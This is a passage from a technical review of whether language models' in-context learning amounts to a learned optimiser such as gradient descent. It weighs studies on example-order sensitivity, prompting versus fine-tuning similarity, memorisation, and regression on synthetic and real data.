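The order of the examples provides a stronger argument. Full-batch gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order cannot affect the result. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders and found that its output probabilities clearly varied. Any algorithm exactly equivalent to the model's in-context learning would have to vary in the same way, which rules out full-batch gradient descent.

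Sensitivity to example order does not rule out learners that process the examples one at a time. Suppose two examples both have the input 1, with outputs 2 and 4, and a learner starts with a coefficient of zero and takes gradient steps of size 0.5. If the output 2 comes first, the coefficient goes to 1 and then 2.5. In the other order, it goes to 2 and stays there. A full-batch step gives 1.5 in either order. Akyürek and colleagues' construction processes examples one at a time, so it can be sensitive to order.

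Stacked gradient steps can also depend on the order of examples in a language model, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The network therefore computes the errors for earlier examples from less data, and uses those errors in later steps. Shen and colleagues tested two sequential methods, stochastic gradient descent and the optimiser Adam, and found LLaMA's in-context learning more sensitive to order than either. But both methods updated the language model's own weights rather than those of a small regression model inside it.

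Shen and colleagues' comparison of outputs has the same limitation. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples that would otherwise go into the prompt, updating either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. However, most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or training times also had little overlap. By this measure, two runs of gradient descent would often look like different algorithms. They also acknowledge that they could not search every sub-model that a prompt might update.

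### Prompting as a kind of fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning of the language model's own weights. In linear attention, the examples contribute $\sum_n v_n k_n^\top q$ to the output for a query vector $q$, where $k_n$ and $v_n$ are key and value vectors. Adding the matrix $\sum_n v_n k_n^\top$ to a layer's weights would have the same effect, and a gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of outer products. But this equivalence holds for any keys and values, including those of a random network, so it does not establish that the change lowers a loss.

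Dai and colleagues therefore also compared prompting with real fine-tuning. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the same kind of model, with 1.3 billion weights, and found problems with the similarity scores. One score compares the directions in which prompting and fine-tuning change a layer's attention output. The original version rescaled the outputs before subtracting them, so two unrelated random changes can score 0.25, higher than the 0.19 that real fine-tuning averaged.

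Deutch and colleagues corrected the scores and added an untrained network as a control. A score of 1 would mean that prompting and fine-tuning changed the network in the same direction. The datasets cover sentiment (SST2, SST5 and MR), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj) and whether one sentence follows from another (CB).

| Dataset | Attention output, trained | Attention output, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
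|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On attention outputs, the trained network did clearly better than the untrained one only on CB. An untrained network cannot learn from examples, so similarity that also appears in one is not evidence of a learned optimiser. The results for attention scores are more mixed. The trained network has a large advantage on SST5, but all the values are far from 1.

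Deutch and colleagues also point out that in fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on gradients from the layers above it, while in a forward pass, a layer receives information only from the layers below. They tried a version of fine-tuning in which each layer learns from its own prediction. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores, but both remained low.

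This is strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' version of the claim, but it does not affect the regression results, where the hypothetical gradient descent adjusts a short list of coefficients and does not need to backpropagate through the network. *Learning without training* (2025) has since revived the idea that context acts as an implicit change to a language model's weights, but describing an effect as a weight change does not identify the algorithm that produced it.

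### Selecting a known task

Many prompts may not require an optimiser. In the translation example at the start, a language model that supplies "dog" for *chien* learned both words in training, and the examples only indicate that it should translate. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that a model can learn efficiently from its prompt when its training data are a mixture of tasks. In their analysis, the prompt mainly identifies the task. Similarly, the regression network that Raventós and colleagues trained on a few task vectors found the stored vector that best fitted the context.

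Shen and colleagues suggest the same explanation for one of their results. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on eight examples gave accuracies between 0.36 and 0.49 on four datasets. Fine-tuning took 512 examples to reach 0.65 to 0.75, roughly what prompting achieved with a few. A learner that relied on the examples alone would struggle to reach that accuracy with so few.

Memory can also contribute more directly. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that adding examples to a prompt usually brings out more memorised training data, and that the examples' inputs matter more for this than their labels. Where examples improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with memorisation, though this was on particular datasets and does not exclude learning. *Illusion or Algorithm?* still calls the mechanism of in-context learning controversial,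 with memorisation and learned algorithms as the competing explanations.

### Newer models and unfamiliar tasks

To separate learning from recall, researchers can use tasks whose answers the model is unlikely to have seen. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine synthetic tasks that used as little natural language as possible, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks included checking whether a string has an even number of zeros and whether a path visits every point of a graph.

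Accuracy generally rose with more examples and was highest with 50 to 100. Replacing the instructions with random words had little effect once there were enough examples, so the models were getting information about the task from the examples. They might have been selecting a familiar procedure, though, since several of the problems are standard in computer science.

Shuffling the same examples also changed accuracy only slightly, so order seems to matter less in long prompts. This is compatible with the LLaMA-7B result, which concerned output probabilities with eight examples.

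The models learned some tasks much better than others. Average accuracy reached 94% on finding a fixed pattern in a string, where the maximum was 95% because de Wynter had deliberately corrupted 5% of the labels. It was 61% on checking whether one string reverses another, and 16% on adding up purchases and payments at a vending machine, the only task that required a numerical answer. Extra examples barely helped on the vending machine task. Accuracy also fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning, but not a robust one. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study excluded reasoning models, so the accuracies are a poor guide to current systems.

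Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, ran a test much closer to the regression task. They gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights up to 49 noisy points from a random function of one to four variables and asked for the value at a new point. The reference method was Gaussian process regression, which predicts

$$\hat y_q = k_q^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y .$$

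Here $y$ lists the outputs in the prompt, $K$ contains the similarities between the example inputs, and $k_q$ contains their similarities to the query. This is ridge regression on nonlinear features of the inputs.

The models' errors generally approached those of the reference method as the number of examples grew, and fell faster for smoother functions. The two larger models did better than the smallest but about equally well as each other. All three had errors well below the expected error of copying the nearest example's output. This is a weak test if the functions and the noise both have variance 0.001, as the paper states. Always predicting zero would then have an expected absolute error of 0.036, and copying the nearest example could do no better. The dependence on smoothness is more informative, because a model has to use the relation between inputs and outputs to benefit from it.

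This is at most a partial match with Gaussian process regression. Akata and colleagues found that rough functions usually explained the predictions better than smooth ones. But the same test also favored rough functions for predictions from a Gaussian process built for smooth functions, so the result partly reflects the broader range of answers that rough functions allow.

Results on real data are less favourable. *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025) gave several models small tables of numbers and compared their predictions with those of ordinary linear regression. On the Servo dataset, linear regression explained 64% of the variance. A version of GPT-5 labelled GPT-5T explained 89%, but GPT-4o explained 18%, and standard GPT-5 did worse than always predicting the average. On another dataset, even GPT-5T did worse than predicting the average, while linear regression explained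 45% of the variance. Such large differences between models and datasets suggest that language models do not all share a single accurate regression rule.

One difficulty is that language models write a number as one or more tokens. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) notes, in its review of language models as regressors, that the usual training loss does not directly measure numerical distance. If the right answer is 5.0, the loss does not inherently penalise 9.4 more than 4.9. The transformers in the regression and sequence-prediction experiments were instead trained directly on squared error, the same quantity that their supposed inner optimiser reduces.
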